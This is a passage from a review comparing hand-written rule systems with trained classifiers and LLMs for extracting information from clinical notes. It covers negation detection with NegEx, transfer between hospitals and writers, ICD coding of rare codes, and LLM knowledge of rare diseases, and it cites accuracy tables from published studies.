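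An ontology can include a disease that the hospital has never seen, because the ontology's authors took it from the medical literature. Rules can also combine entries. With entries for 50 findings, 40 locations and 10 types of border, 100 in all, a grammar can describe 20,000 combinations, including many that no one has ever reported. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect a symbolic system to cope with rare combinations of facts. But this approach works only if the program recognizes each part and the parts combine in a regular way, which they don't in "bone mass density".

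LLMs also draw on knowledge from outside the local notes. A misspelling or slang term that is rare in one hospital's notes may be common on the internet, so an LLM may interpret it correctly even if no rule-writer foresaw it and no local sample contained it. The premise that learned models do worst on rare patterns therefore holds better for a classifier trained mainly on local notes than for an LLM. Abbreviations that only one clinic uses are harder to interpret, because neither a general dictionary nor an LLM's training text is likely to contain them.

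### The cost of the last few cases

Taira and colleagues expect a model to need "substantial effort" from people with medical expertise, and numerous rounds of revision at many sites, before it covers its task. Linking existing ontologies adds work because they differ in syntax, labels and intended use. Taira and colleagues also ask whether anyone can define a complete model in advance, and warn that missing or mistaken constraints could seriously harm performance on new text.

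Landgrebe and Smith recall that Patrick Hayes thought it would take about 10,000 predicates (formal terms for properties and relations) to capture everyday reasoning about physical objects. They add that logic-based systems rarely reached practical applications, partly because logics that computers can process quickly are too weak to express much of what people mean. In *Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine*, Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues (2026), who favour hybrid systems, likewise describe symbolic systems as transparent but hard to develop and maintain. They also think AI models often struggle with the "long tail" of rare conditions and differences between patients.

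The returns on this effort shrink as the cases get rarer. In a collection of 100,000 notes, a rule for a wording that occurs in 1% of them affects 1,000 notes. A rule for a wording that occurs in one note out of 50,000 affects two, and may take just as long to write and test. A team with a fixed budget will naturally write the first rule and postpone the second, so its money will go to common cases, which a neural model would probably have handled anyway.

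Taira and colleagues reply that medical informatics has a long history of building large ontologies and works closely with doctors. They add that groups could write separate parts in parallel and that new applications could reuse them. They speculate that such efforts would be enough, which is more plausible for tumour descriptions in radiology reports than for everything a GP might write.

### When a trace becomes hard to follow

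Large rule bases can also lose some of the transparency that justifies building them, because their rules can interact. One hundred rules form 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 rules form 499,500. Most pairs never affect the same sentence, but a developer who changes a rule has to know which pairs do. Taira and colleagues limit this problem by giving each concept its own local grammar, so that changing the grammar for sizes should not affect the grammar for anatomy. The rules that settle conflicts between hypotheses can't be local in this way, because they compare the results of different grammars.

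A complete trace would also be far too long for a doctor to read. Even for the search for lost keys, Nirenburg and colleagues displayed only some of the many panels. They accept that explaining something to a patient requires further decisions about what to include and how to express it, and that these are hard to make well. They see explanation mainly as a way to earn users' trust, and treat help for developers as a separate matter. An engineer who knows which step to look for may still find a long trace valuable.

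### Words that the parser cannot place

Rules will always have gaps in coverage, but advocates of symbolic systems have a good reply to this objection. Words the parser can't interpret, such as "x 17 years", can reveal some of the gaps, and the parser can then abstain. A neural model doesn't leave words unparsed, so it lacks this warning. For a hospital worried about silent failures, the warning could matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

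The parser flags only words that match nothing in its dictionary. Suppose a note reads "known MS, stable", and the doctor means mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. If the dictionary lists "MS" only as multiple sclerosis, the parser finds a match and records the wrong disease without warning. A theorem prover wouldn't help, because it guarantees only that a conclusion follows from the formulae, and the formulae already contain the mistake. Landgrebe and Smith's statement that rule-based systems report their failures is therefore true only of some failures. An LLM might do better if other sentences in the note mentioned a heart murmur, though it could also give the wrong disease in confident language.

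Flags also take time to review. Clinical notes contain so many typing errors and private abbreviations that a strict parser might leave some words unparsed in a large share of them. If it flagged 2,000 of 10,000 notes, staff would have to read all 2,000, or developers would have to decide which unparsed words are harmless. That decision would become a rule, and if the rule were wrong, some failures would again go unflagged.

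### A design without test results

In a paper that first appeared in 2022, Taira and colleagues propose a design but report no accuracy results. They set a demanding standard for evaluation, saying that developers should ask how often unexpected results harm patients, how often the system can't give a satisfactory answer, and how quickly the team corrects errors that users report. The 2023 journal version of *Design considerations for a hierarchical semantic compositional framework* adds more measures, including the hours spent building the model and the time needed to debug a faulty definition. These measures would test the claim that the design is relatively easy to debug, but the paper gives no figures for any of them.

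Both versions end with a promise of details "in the near future" about a prototype for tumour descriptions. The idea goes back at least to *Hierarchical semantic structures for medical NLP* (2013), by Taira and Arnold. No evaluation of the prototype seems to have appeared as of December 2026. The closest published work from Taira's department may be a thesis by Huang (2021), whose committee Taira chaired. It tests a transformer-based text classifier, the same broad kind of neural model as BERT, on radiology reports. The classifier determines whether a tumour exists, whether it has changed and how significant the change is.

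## Direct comparisons on clinical notes, including notes from new hospitals and writers

Several research groups have compared the scores of hand-written rules and learned models on the same clinical text. These comparisons don't test Taira and colleagues' case for a layered parser, because none of them included one. Most of the symbolic systems were lists of text patterns, some with a medical dictionary. But such lists are common in medical research, and the comparisons give a fair idea of when they do better or worse than a learned model.

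### Template reports on pulmonary embolism

*Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of extracting details about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, from 2,923 CT reports. The reports came from a German radiology service covering 14 hospitals. The radiologists had filled in a template, but they could edit the text afterwards, and some had reworded an entry or added a remark. Each report had 14 fields, such as whether there was a clot, where it was and whether the right side of the heart was under strain.

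The symbolic system accepted a field only if the text exactly matched a permitted value and didn't contradict the rest of the report. The researchers also gave 22 LLMs a definition of each field and a list of permitted answers, but no worked examples. Eight radiologists did the same task by hand.

| Reader | F1 | Fields correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match rules | 0.81 | 98.5% |
| Eight radiologists, pooled | 0.92 | 99.5% |
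| GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025) | 0.98 | 99.4% |
| Falcon3-10b | 0.98 | 99.5% |
| Rules first, with an LLM for the fields they failed on (median of 22 LLMs) | 0.99 | 99.8% |

Falcon3-10b is small enough to run on one powerful workstation, so a hospital could use it without sending its reports to an outside company. Some other small models did much worse. The weakest, DeepSeek-R1-1.5b, scored 0.65, well below the rules.

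The rules couldn't read 769 of the 40,922 fields and marked all of them as invalid. The scoring counted most of these abstentions as errors, so the scores don't reflect the advantage of having these fields flagged. Falcon3-10b made about 200 errors, compared with about 650 for the rules, but nothing marked which of its answers were wrong. A hospital with staff to check the flagged fields might reasonably prefer the rules.

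The answer key also favoured the rules. When the rules accepted a field, the researchers treated the rules' output as correct, so the rules couldn't lose a point on it. Two radiologists worked out the right answers only for the fields marked invalid. Fink and colleagues checked 400 randomly chosen accepted fields and found no mistakes, but a sample of that size is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.75%, or about 300 of the accepted fields.

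This bias makes the LLMs' lead over the rules more convincing, because the test favored the rules. It makes the combined system's small lead over the best LLMs less convincing, because that system passed on the rules' accepted answers unchanged, and these were automatically scored as correct. The combined system's most common remaining error occurred in fields where the text was so ambiguous or contradictory that even the radiologists could not settle on a value. The rules correctly left these fields as invalid, but the LLM then filled in a value.

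### The effort behind the rules

How far rule-based systems fall behind depends heavily on how much work went into them. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs and a rule-based system on 1,664 questions about 183 patients who had been screened for, diagnosed with or treated for breast cancer. One question was whether the patient had received neoadjuvant therapy, which is treatment before surgery to shrink the tumour. Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024, answered 95.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for the rule-based system.

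That rule-based system only searched the record for fixed strings of characters. Its score shows that such a search can't answer most of these questions, but it doesn't show how well a carefully built symbolic system would do.

The choice of LLM mattered about as much as the choice between rules and LLMs. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got only 50.4% right, and on the question about neoadjuvant therapy the scores ranged from 4.7% to 98.7%. Models adapted to medicine or to Finnish had no consistent advantage. The numerical format also made a difference. Llama-3.1-70B fell to 65.1% when the researchers stored its weights in 8-bit form, but scored 92.1% in the more compact 4-bit form. A hospital would have to test the exact version it planned to run.

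The string search had the advantage that rephrasing a question never changed its answer. Llama-3.1-70B gave equivalent answers to two wordings of the same question 97.3% of the time. In a few cases, one wording produced the correct answer and the other produced a clinically significant error. Clinically significant errors made up 2.9% of its outputs.

A study of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, was a much fairer test of the rules. In *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, Schmidt, Ibing and colleagues (2026) used notes from the Mount Sinai health system in New York to identify patients' complications and their age at diagnosis. The complications included strictures, which are narrowed stretches of bowel, and fistulas, which are abnormal passages between organs. The researchers wrote patterns to find this information, linked them to a large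 medical vocabulary and refined them on a separate set of labelled notes. They then compared the resulting system with a November 2023 version of GPT-4.

On 150 notes, the rules and GPT-4 performed almost equally. The rules had an F1 of 0.92 for strictures, fistulas and abscesses and 0.93 for complications around the anus, compared with 0.90 and 0.92 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did better on age at diagnosis, with an F1 of 0.93 against 0.82 on 80 notes, because doctors record it in many ways, as an age, a year, or the number of years since diagnosis. The rules missed about a fifth of the ages and GPT-4 missed none, but GPT-4 was worse at leaving the answer blank when it should have.

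The rules and GPT-4 both did worse when they had to combine all of a patient's notes. For the bowel complications, the F1 fell to 0.58 for the rules and 0.66 for GPT-4. Some of that drop occurred because the people who labelled the patients had used parts of the record that neither system received.

The bigger difference was in development time. The rules for complications took about two months of full-time work and the rules for age another two weeks, whereas the GPT-4 prompt took about a day. The prompt was quick to write because it reused annotation guidelines that doctors had already written, along with three labelled examples. Both approaches still needed a test set, for which annotators had to label thousands of sentences. Building an LLM system that a hospital could trust therefore takes more than a day, but the prompt still saved a lot of development time with roughly equal accuracy.

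The rule-based system in this study wasn't purely symbolic, either. To decide whether a note affirmed or denied a complication, the team first tried medspaCy, a free toolkit of hand-written rules for clinical text. It then switched to a BERT-based classifier, which led to fewer missed complications. The results labeled "rule-based" therefore depend partly on a neural model.

The two systems also made different mistakes. The rules sometimes mislabeled a narrowed neck artery as a narrowed bowel, because doctors call both a stenosis. The rules and GPT-4 agreed on at least 90% of the notes, and on those notes their shared answer had an F1 between 0.97 and 1.00. A hospital could accept those answers and send only the disagreements to a person for review.

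### The number of labelled examples

Rules can beat a trained classifier simply because the classifier had too few training examples. *A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records* (Dong, Delange and colleagues, 2026) compares keyword rules with CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, and with Mixtral-8x7B, an LLM from 2023. The task was to find six pieces of information in French hospital records, including smoking, heart failure and a family history of cancer.

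For family history of cancer, the rules had a macro-F1 of 0.94 and CamemBERT had 0.73. CamemBERT had the highest score for smoking and heart failure, which had hundreds of examples. Mixtral generally scored between the two, and it took 12 to 24 seconds per sentence, which was too slow for the hospital's hardware.

The researchers labelled sentences in two rounds, so their results also show how quickly a classifier improves with more examples. After the first round they had 22 sentences saying that a patient had COPD, a chronic lung disease, and CamemBERT recognized none of them. After the second round they had 388, and its F1 was 0.99. For heart failure, going from 46 examples to 229 raised the F1 from 0.24 to 0.90. For family history of cancer, the second round added only two examples to the original five.

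The rules' advantage therefore rests on seven sentences. The researchers divided their data into three parts and tested on one part at a time, so each test contained two or three of the seven, and a single sentence could change the score a great deal. The way they found the sentences also helped the rules. To avoid labelling thousands of irrelevant sentences, they used keyword rules to choose most of the text for labelling, and all seven examples came from that selection. A random sample of 1,200 sentences contained none. If a doctor described a family history in words that no keyword rule matched, the sentence would probably not have appeared in the test. Dong and colleagues reduced this problem by pooling the selection rules for all six conditions, but they couldn't remove it.

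It is still plausible that rules do better when examples are this scarce. The study's affiliations include a private firm, Kereval, and the researchers were evaluating their own pipeline. Their claims for the pipeline as a whole therefore warrant some caution, though less is needed for a result in which its central classifier lost.

### Fixed and free wording

Rules did best on short notes that diabetes patients wrote about their exercise. Patients in Austria can record their activity in a telehealth system called DiabMemory and add a message in their own words. In *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients*, Wiesmüller, Kreiner and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 search patterns for types of activity and a few more for durations, distances and other numbers. They compared these with Mistral-7B, a small LLM they could run locally, on 1,000 notes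 from 112 patients whose messages they had not used to write the patterns.

| Task | Rules, F1 | Mistral-7B, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the note about physical activity? | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Type of activity | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Duration | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Distance | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Heart rate | 1.00 | 0.93 |

This was easy to do with rules because the patients wrote many things the same way each time. For example, they nearly always gave their heart rate as a range of numbers followed by "Puls", so one pattern was enough. Mistral made errors on details that a pattern handles well. It read "6, 73 Km" as 673 kilometres, and it reported cycling for a note that contained only a distance and a time.

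This result doesn't show that rules beat LLMs in general on such notes, because Mistral-7B is tiny by the standards of late 2026. The researchers also tried a stronger model, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, but privacy restrictions kept them from sending it real notes. Instead, they gave it 100 artificial notes that Mistral had written, with prompts they had tuned for Mistral. At identifying types of activity, GPT-4.1 scored 0.86 and the rules scored 0.96. Five of GPT-4.1's six misses were housework or gardening, which the prompt had not listed as exercise, so an extra line of instructions might have closed the gap. Both scored perfectly on durations, but only five notes contained one. The published counts for a third task, deciding whether a note was about activity, can't all be right, because they imply 69 activity notes in the scoring of the rules and 33 in the scoring of the LLMs, although the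 notes were the same.

The people who wrote the rules also knew the material unusually well. Their institute had helped build DiabMemory, and they had years of its messages to study. They say the patterns took much longer to develop than the prompts and might do worse on notes with less uniform wording.

A Japanese study shows the effect of wording within a single set of notes. Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, extracted symptoms, vaccinations and dates from primary care notes. Physicians read the 622 training notes and turned what they saw into search patterns. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) 18 examples in its prompt, and they trained Gemma 2 27B, an LLM from Google that anyone can download, on 500 of the notes. The F1 scores on 151 other notes were:

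| Information | Physicians' rules | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemma 2 27B, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, muscle or joint pain | 0.926 | 0.945 | 0.926 |
| Respiratory symptoms | 0.892 | 0.936 | 0.938 |
| Vaccinations | 0.437 | 0.755 | 0.836 |
| Date when symptoms began | 0.168 | 0.895 | 0.957 |
| Average of all nine categories | 0.685 | 0.875 | 0.906 |

Japanese doctors use much the same words as each other to mention fatigue and pain, and the rules handled these symptoms as well as a model that costs many times more to run. But the rules got very few of the dates when symptoms began right. A note might say "yesterday morning", and the program has to work out the date from the day of the visit.

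Some of that failure probably comes from these particular rules. Once a program has recognized "yesterday", subtracting a day is trivial, and a specialist with two months might have covered most of the common phrases. The physicians' score of 0.168 is a fair estimate of what a hospital would get from a modest effort, but better rules could score higher.

Employees of M3 Inc., which supplied the notes, and the vaccine maker Moderna co-wrote the study. Neither company makes any of the models compared, so there is little reason to suspect bias in the ranking of rules and LLMs. The companies may have a greater interest in the broader claim that such notes could support disease surveillance, which the study did not test.

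### How NegEx decides that a finding is absent

Negation is a good test of whether a system works at a new hospital, because every hospital's notes contain it and researchers have studied it for decades. The best-known method, NegEx, dates from 2001. It takes the medical terms that another program has found and identifies which ones the writer negated.

It first looks for a trigger, such as "no", "denies" or "negative for". It then ignores phrases that resemble a denial but aren't one, such as "no change", since an unchanged mass is still there. Finally, it marks as absent any medical term within reach of the trigger. According to *Comparison of Rule-based and Neural Network Models for Negation Detection* (Sykes, Grivas and colleagues, 2021), the original NegEx set this reach as a number of words, and a later version, ConText, extended it to the whole sentence.

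*Negation's Not Solved* (Wu, Miller and colleagues, 2014) shows why the reach matters with the phrase "no evidence of coughing, rales, or wheezing". (Rales are crackling sounds in the lungs.) Suppose the trigger is "no" and the reach is five words. The program counts "evidence", "of", "coughing", "rales" and "or", so it marks coughing and rales as absent but leaves wheezing as present, contrary to what the doctor wrote. If the list of triggers contains the whole phrase "no evidence of", the count starts after "of", and "wheezing" is the fourth word, within reach.

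Extending the reach to the end of the sentence would also fix this example, but it would cause errors in others. In "no wheezing today, still coughing at night", a program with that rule would mark the cough as absent too, unless somebody had listed "still" as a word that ends the denial. Another solution is to analyse the grammar of the sentence and follow the links from "no" to each term, however far apart they are. This works well on full sentences but may work poorly on notes that lack verbs and punctuation.

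Neural models have no list of triggers to maintain, but they make the same kind of errors. In the French study, CamemBERT classified a phrase meaning "untreated type 2 diabetes" as negating diabetes, because the doctor had typed "non" directly after the abbreviation for the disease. Many of the LLM errors in the Japanese study involved notes such as "Diarrhea, nausea negative." The word "negative" may apply to both symptoms or only the second, and Yoshihara and colleagues doubt that experts would agree on which.

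### Moving to another hospital

By 2014, published scores for negation were so high that many researchers considered the problem solved. Wu and colleagues tested that belief by running the same programs on four collections of text. One was a public test set from the Pittsburgh hospitals where NegEx had been developed. SHARP contained radiology and breast cancer notes from two other American institutions. Most of i2b2 was discharge summaries, and MiPACQ mixed clinical notes with doctors' questions and encyclopedia articles. Alongside NegEx they tested a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that learns from labelled examples but isn't a neural network. The F1 scores were:

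| Program | NegEx test set | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx rules, unchanged | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Classifier trained on the other three collections | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Classifier trained on the same collection | no valid test | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

NegEx did very well on text from its home hospitals and much worse elsewhere. The classifier also did worse on unfamiliar text, scoring 0.94 on SHARP when it was trained on other SHARP notes and 0.79 when it wasn't. Training on more varied text didn't reliably help. A classifier trained only on i2b2 scored 0.95 on the NegEx test set, but its score fell to 0.70 when the two other collections were added to its training data.

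The SHARP test contained only 48 denied terms, so a few errors could noticeably change the score. The people who labelled the four collections also followed different conventions. In i2b2, "afebrile" (without fever) counted as a denial, while the other collections required a separate word such as "no". A program could therefore lose points on a new collection for following the old one's conventions, even if it interpreted the sentence correctly. Wu and colleagues looked for a single cause of the drop, such as the length of the terms or the amount of training data, and found none that fully explained it. They advised labelling some local text, or adapting the rules, before relying on any such program.

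More recent tools have the same problem to different degrees. Researchers compared medspaCy with CAN-BERT, a BERT-based classifier trained on notes from other hospitals, on 984 radiology reports from a large American health system, without training either on local reports. Of 2,800 medical terms, 387 were denied, and each program found a little under 80% of these. But nearly two-thirds of the terms medspaCy marked as denied were marked wrongly, compared with fewer than a quarter for CAN-BERT. The F1 scores were 0.49 for medspaCy and 0.78 for CAN-BERT.

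Two of the researchers' choices probably widened the gap somewhat. They treated "No clear pneumothorax" as uncertain rather than as a denial, which puts any rule that looks for "no" at a disadvantage. They also set CAN-BERT's confidence threshold for reporting a denial to the value that worked best on these same reports. Even so, CAN-BERT's lead is large, and it fits the experience of the Crohn's disease team, which had replaced medspaCy's negation rules with a similar classifier.

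Rules can work well on notes from a new place. Sykes and colleagues wrote negation rules for brain scan reports from the Edinburgh Stroke Study and tested them on reports from Tayside, another part of Scotland, without using any Tayside text to develop them. The rules had a higher F1 there than two small neural networks trained on the Edinburgh reports, and also beat two ready-made rule systems. Adding some labelled Tayside reports to the networks' training data narrowed the gap.

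This was a small change, since both sets contained brain scan reports from the same country. The task was also simpler than in most other studies because the researchers counted uncertain findings as absent. But the ready-made rule systems did worse than the Edinburgh system on the same reports, probably because the Edinburgh team had written its rules for the type of report that both sets contained. The neural networks were of a kind that BERT and LLMs have since replaced.

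### Moving to another writer

A system may encounter a new writing style even within the same hospital. Kaster, Hillis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of rule- and large language model-based phenotype extraction from clinical notes*, studied notes on neurofibromatosis type 1, a rare genetic disorder that affects several organ systems. They built one rule-based pipeline and three that used LLMs, and refined all four on one physician's notes. They then applied the pipelines to the notes of a second physician who treated the same disease.

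Without further changes, the rules' performance fell by 8.8% on the second physician's notes, while the LLMs' fell by 4.4% to 5.1%. After the researchers refined the pipelines again for that physician's vocabulary, the rules outperformed the LLMs, as they had on the first physician's notes.

Which system is better therefore depends on whether anyone will do that second round of work. A research team that studies one disease with two specialists can do it. A hospital with hundreds of doctors, and new ones every year, would have to keep adjusting its rules and would see the larger drop between adjustments. Two physicians are also too few to show how much the drop varies from one writer to the next.

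New notes can differ in their patients as well as their doctors. About four-fifths of the Japanese test notes mentioned COVID-19. On the 31 that didn't, the rules' average F1 was 0.61, compared with 0.70 on the COVID-19 notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell further, from 0.89 to 0.74, while the trained Gemma model's hardly changed. So few notes are weak evidence, but they suggest that an LLM working from a few examples can also lose accuracy when the mix of cases shifts.

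### A newer LLM against trained classifiers

Researchers have compared rules only with LLMs from 2025 or earlier. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer LLM, GPT-5.3 Chat, but no rule-based system. The study used 6,000 radiology reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital and checked whether a program could detect when an urgent finding, such as a fracture or a tumour, was reported as absent. Three types of BERT-style classifier, trained on 4,200 labelled reports, reached F1 scores between 0.982 and 0.985. GPT-5.3 Chat, with ten examples in its prompt, scored 0.974.

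The researchers pooled reports from three hospital branches before dividing them into training and test sets, so each classifier could learn the reporting habits of all three before it was tested. The scores therefore show how well the classifiers work at branches whose reports they were trained on, and would probably be lower at a fourth branch.

The labels in this study also followed a local convention. If a report found no sign of a stroke on CT but suggested an MRI scan to rule out a very recent one, the researchers labelled the second mention negative too, because they didn't want it to trigger an alert. Another hospital might well want the alert. A classifier can learn such a convention from thousands of labelled reports, whereas a user has to state it explicitly for an LLM. This may explain part of the classifiers' small lead.

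The classifiers' lead also depended on having many labelled reports. With 42 to 840 reports, they had no significant advantage over any of the study's three LLMs. Weng and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 63 to 126 hours to label all 4,200 reports, compared with 6 to 12 hours to develop the prompt. The prompting time is approximate because they reconstructed it afterwards from their logs.

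Once somebody has done the labelling, however, a classifier is much faster and cheaper to run. ALBERT, for example, processed 1,200 reports in under a minute for about one US cent in total. GPT-5.3 Chat took 35 minutes and cost $21.80, or nearly two cents per report. At that price, a study of a few thousand patients would cost little, but processing a million reports would cost about $18,000.

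## Tests that sort results by how rare the case is

The high averages on the Taiwanese radiology reports may hide failures on the few unusual ones. Some researchers avoid this problem by sorting their results by how rare each case is. They do this mainly for diagnosis codes and rare diseases, because both are easy to count. A program can count how often a code occurs in a dataset, and registries such as Orphanet record roughly how many people have a given disease. Unusual wording is much harder to count, and none of the tests below sorts by it.

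### Diagnosis codes in three frequency bands

When a patient leaves an American hospital, a professional coder reads the discharge summary, which is the doctors' account of the stay, and assigns codes from the ICD-10 list. The coder looks up each condition in an alphabetical index, then checks the code in the Tabular List, which gives the rules for using it. Official guidelines settle other questions, such as whether to code a condition the doctors only suspected.

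In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (September 2026), Yock, Cao and colleagues tested several systems on this task, using summaries from MIMIC-IV, a large research collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. They called a code rare if it occurred up to 100 times in the training data, uncommon if it occurred 101 to 1,000 times, and common above that. To get enough rare codes, they grouped notes by their rarest code and chose 50 from each band. The 150 notes contained 233 rare codes, 660 uncommon ones and 1,403 common ones.

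The first system was PLM-ICD, the trained classifier from 2022, which had learned from MIMIC-IV. The second was the workflow that Motzfeldt and colleagues designed, in which an LLM always goes through the same four steps: analysing the note, locating candidate codes, assigning codes and verifying them. In the third, an LLM could consult the index, the Tabular List and the guidelines in any order and as often as it needed. It could submit only codes that it had found in a search, so it couldn't invent any. The micro-F1 scores were:

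| System | Rare | Uncommon | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD (trained classifier) | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 |
| Fixed workflow, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 |
| Fixed workflow, GPT-5.2 | 0.341 | 0.353 | 0.436 |
| Free look-up, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 |
| Free look-up, GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.368 | 0.538 |

The classifier did best on common codes, but its score on rare ones was about a third as high. Taira and colleagues would expect this of a model that learns from local examples. The fixed workflow with Claude scored almost as well on rare codes as on common ones, and its lead over the classifier on rare codes is too large to be chance. The choice of LLM mattered a great deal, since the same workflow with GPT-5.2 scored 0.341. Both LLMs are older than the strongest models of December 2026, which might do better.

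"Rare" here means rare in one hospital's records, and an LLM's training data may include a great deal about a disease that the Boston coders recorded only twice. The hospital's codes also contain errors, including codes for conditions the summary never mentions, so even a system that interpreted every summary correctly would score below 1.

### What the code books added

Yock and colleagues also ran the free look-up system without its reference books, so the LLM had to assign codes from memory. On rare codes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.182 without the books, no better than the classifier, and 0.354 with them. On common codes, the books raised its score less, from 0.498 to 0.577. Qwen 3.5 Plus and GLM-5 Turbo also roughly doubled their scores on rare codes with the books.

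Most of Claude's gain came from assigning fewer wrong codes. From memory it found about 75 of the 233 rare codes, but it assigned roughly 590, so more than 500 were wrong. With the books it found about 93 and assigned roughly 290. Part of the reason may be that the look-up system blocks invented codes, which never occur in the training data and would therefore count as mistakes in the rare band.

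One test note shows how the books can help. The patient had pain in the lower right abdomen, and the discharge diagnosis was "colitis vs. acute uncomplicated appendicitis". Claude looked up both conditions, then found a guideline for hospital inpatients that says to code uncertain diagnoses joined by "vs" as confirmed. Claude assigned both codes, which matched the hospital's. It also coded the sleep apnoea in the patient's medical history, which counted as an error because the hospital's coders had left it out. The process took 14 look-ups and 80 seconds.

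The index, the Tabular List and the guidelines are all explicit, human-written knowledge, and they helped most on rare codes, which supports part of the case for symbolic systems. But the LLM still read the note, chose what to look up and decided which codes applied, and most of its remaining errors arose in that last step. Across all its test notes, Claude's searches returned about 67,000 codes. Claude submitted fewer than 3% of them, and just over half of the submitted codes were right. The LLMs tested had checked between 74% and 95% of their wrong codes in the Tabular List before submitting them.

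### Injury codes that need several linked steps

Some codes are difficult because they have to be assigned together. If a patient falls off a ladder at home and breaks a wrist, the coder needs one code for the fracture, another for the fall and a third for the location. Many of these codes also end in a character that shows the stage of treatment, which has to match across the codes. Yock and colleagues collected 153 notes with injuries, poisonings or external causes, which contained 480 codes of this kind.

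| System | Rare | Uncommon | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD (trained classifier) | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.435 |
| Fixed workflow, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Free look-up, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.280 |

The workflow that had done best on rare codes got almost none of these right, even the common ones. Yock and colleagues think its fixed search step never retrieves the paired codes for cause and place, and the workflow has no way to go back for them. The same LLM did far better when it could choose its own order of work, so the fault is probably in the procedure designed around it. Hand-written procedures can also fail on combinations their designers didn't plan for.

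The LLMs rarely produced the linked codes from memory. Claude found 4 of the 145 common ones without the books and 35 when it could look them up. When the look-up systems missed a code, it was usually because none of their searches had returned it, as happened with 66% of the missed injury codes and 83% of the missed place codes. A note may mention a kitchen only in passing, but the guidelines require a code for it. The classifier, which looks nothing up, did best on the common linked codes, perhaps because it had seen the same combinations many times in training.

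### Codes seen ten times or fewer

A classifier can still learn something from a rare code that occurs 80 times in the training data, but most codes are much rarer. *CoLa-ICD* (Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the roughly 26,000 codes in MIMIC-IV occurred ten times or fewer in training. An ordinary trained classifier called PLM-CA had a micro-F1 of 0.023 on these codes, compared with 0.598 on codes that occurred more than 500 times.

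CoLa-ICD is also a trained classifier, but its developers added information about each code. They took synonyms from the UMLS, a large medical vocabulary, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write abbreviations and common clinical phrases. A code for "history of tobacco use" can then match a note containing "quit tobacco". The classifier also uses records of which codes tend to occur together and is trained to tell similar codes apart. It scored 0.204 on the rarest codes and 0.659 on the most common ones. In one note, it linked "actual drinking of bleach" to the code for poisoning by a caustic substance, which the best earlier classifier had missed.

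When Cheng and colleagues removed the added terms, the score on the rarest codes fell from 0.204 to 0.155. Medical knowledge therefore helped, but the rest of the design accounts for much of the lead over PLM-CA. Some of that knowledge came from an LLM rather than from people. A score of 0.204 is still poor, because a system with precision and recall both at that level would miss about four in five of the rarest codes, and about four in five of those it reported would be wrong.

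Open LLMs also did badly on rare codes, though on a harder task. In *MERLIN-DDx* (2026), Frick, Fast and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 7,299 hospital stays to predict a patient's discharge codes from the information available on admission. The training data included written-out diagnostic reasoning as well as the final codes. The largest model had an average F1 of 40.1 out of 100 on codes with at least 100 training examples, 23.3 on codes with 10 to 99, and 9.6 on codes with fewer than ten. Before this training, it scored 26.3 on the most common codes and 5.7 on the rarest.

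These scores can't be compared directly with those for discharge summaries. Doctors often discover a condition only after admission, so some of the correct codes had no basis in the text. But the models had to predict only the first three characters of each code, which is easier than predicting the whole code. The drop from 40.1 to 9.6 within a single test is more informative than either score alone. The extra training and a larger model both helped with rare codes, but neither made up for how seldom those codes occurred in the training data.

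### What language models know about rare diseases

A disease can also be rare among patients everywhere, and symbolic systems have long been used in practice for such diseases. Curators read published case reports and record the signs and symptoms of each disease, using terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). A program can then compare a patient's findings with these profiles and rank the diseases by how well they match.

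Such programs often give more weight to findings that few diseases share. If a finding t occurs in n of the N diseases on file, its weight, called information content, is

IC(t) = −ln(n / N)

In a database of 8,000 diseases, a finding that occurs in 2,000 of them has a weight of 1.4, while one that occurs in only 10 has a weight of 6.7. The formula doesn't use the number of patients, so a disease that only three people have ever had can rank first if someone has recorded its findings.

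LLMs were trained on many of the same reports, but they reproduce the curated profiles poorly. In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) asked six LLMs for the main features and causal genes of 10,892 rare diseases. They measured the overlap with the curated lists by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on either. The median overlap was below 0.10 for all six models. For example, if the curators list 15 features, the model lists 10 and they share two, the overlap is 2/23, or 0.09.

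This measure gives no credit for a slightly more general term. On a more lenient measure that counts related terms as partial matches, the two commercial models scored about 0.55 out of 1. They did better on genes, with a median recall of 0.64 for Claude 3.7 and 0.61 for GPT-4, probably because a gene has one standard symbol while doctors describe symptoms in many ways.

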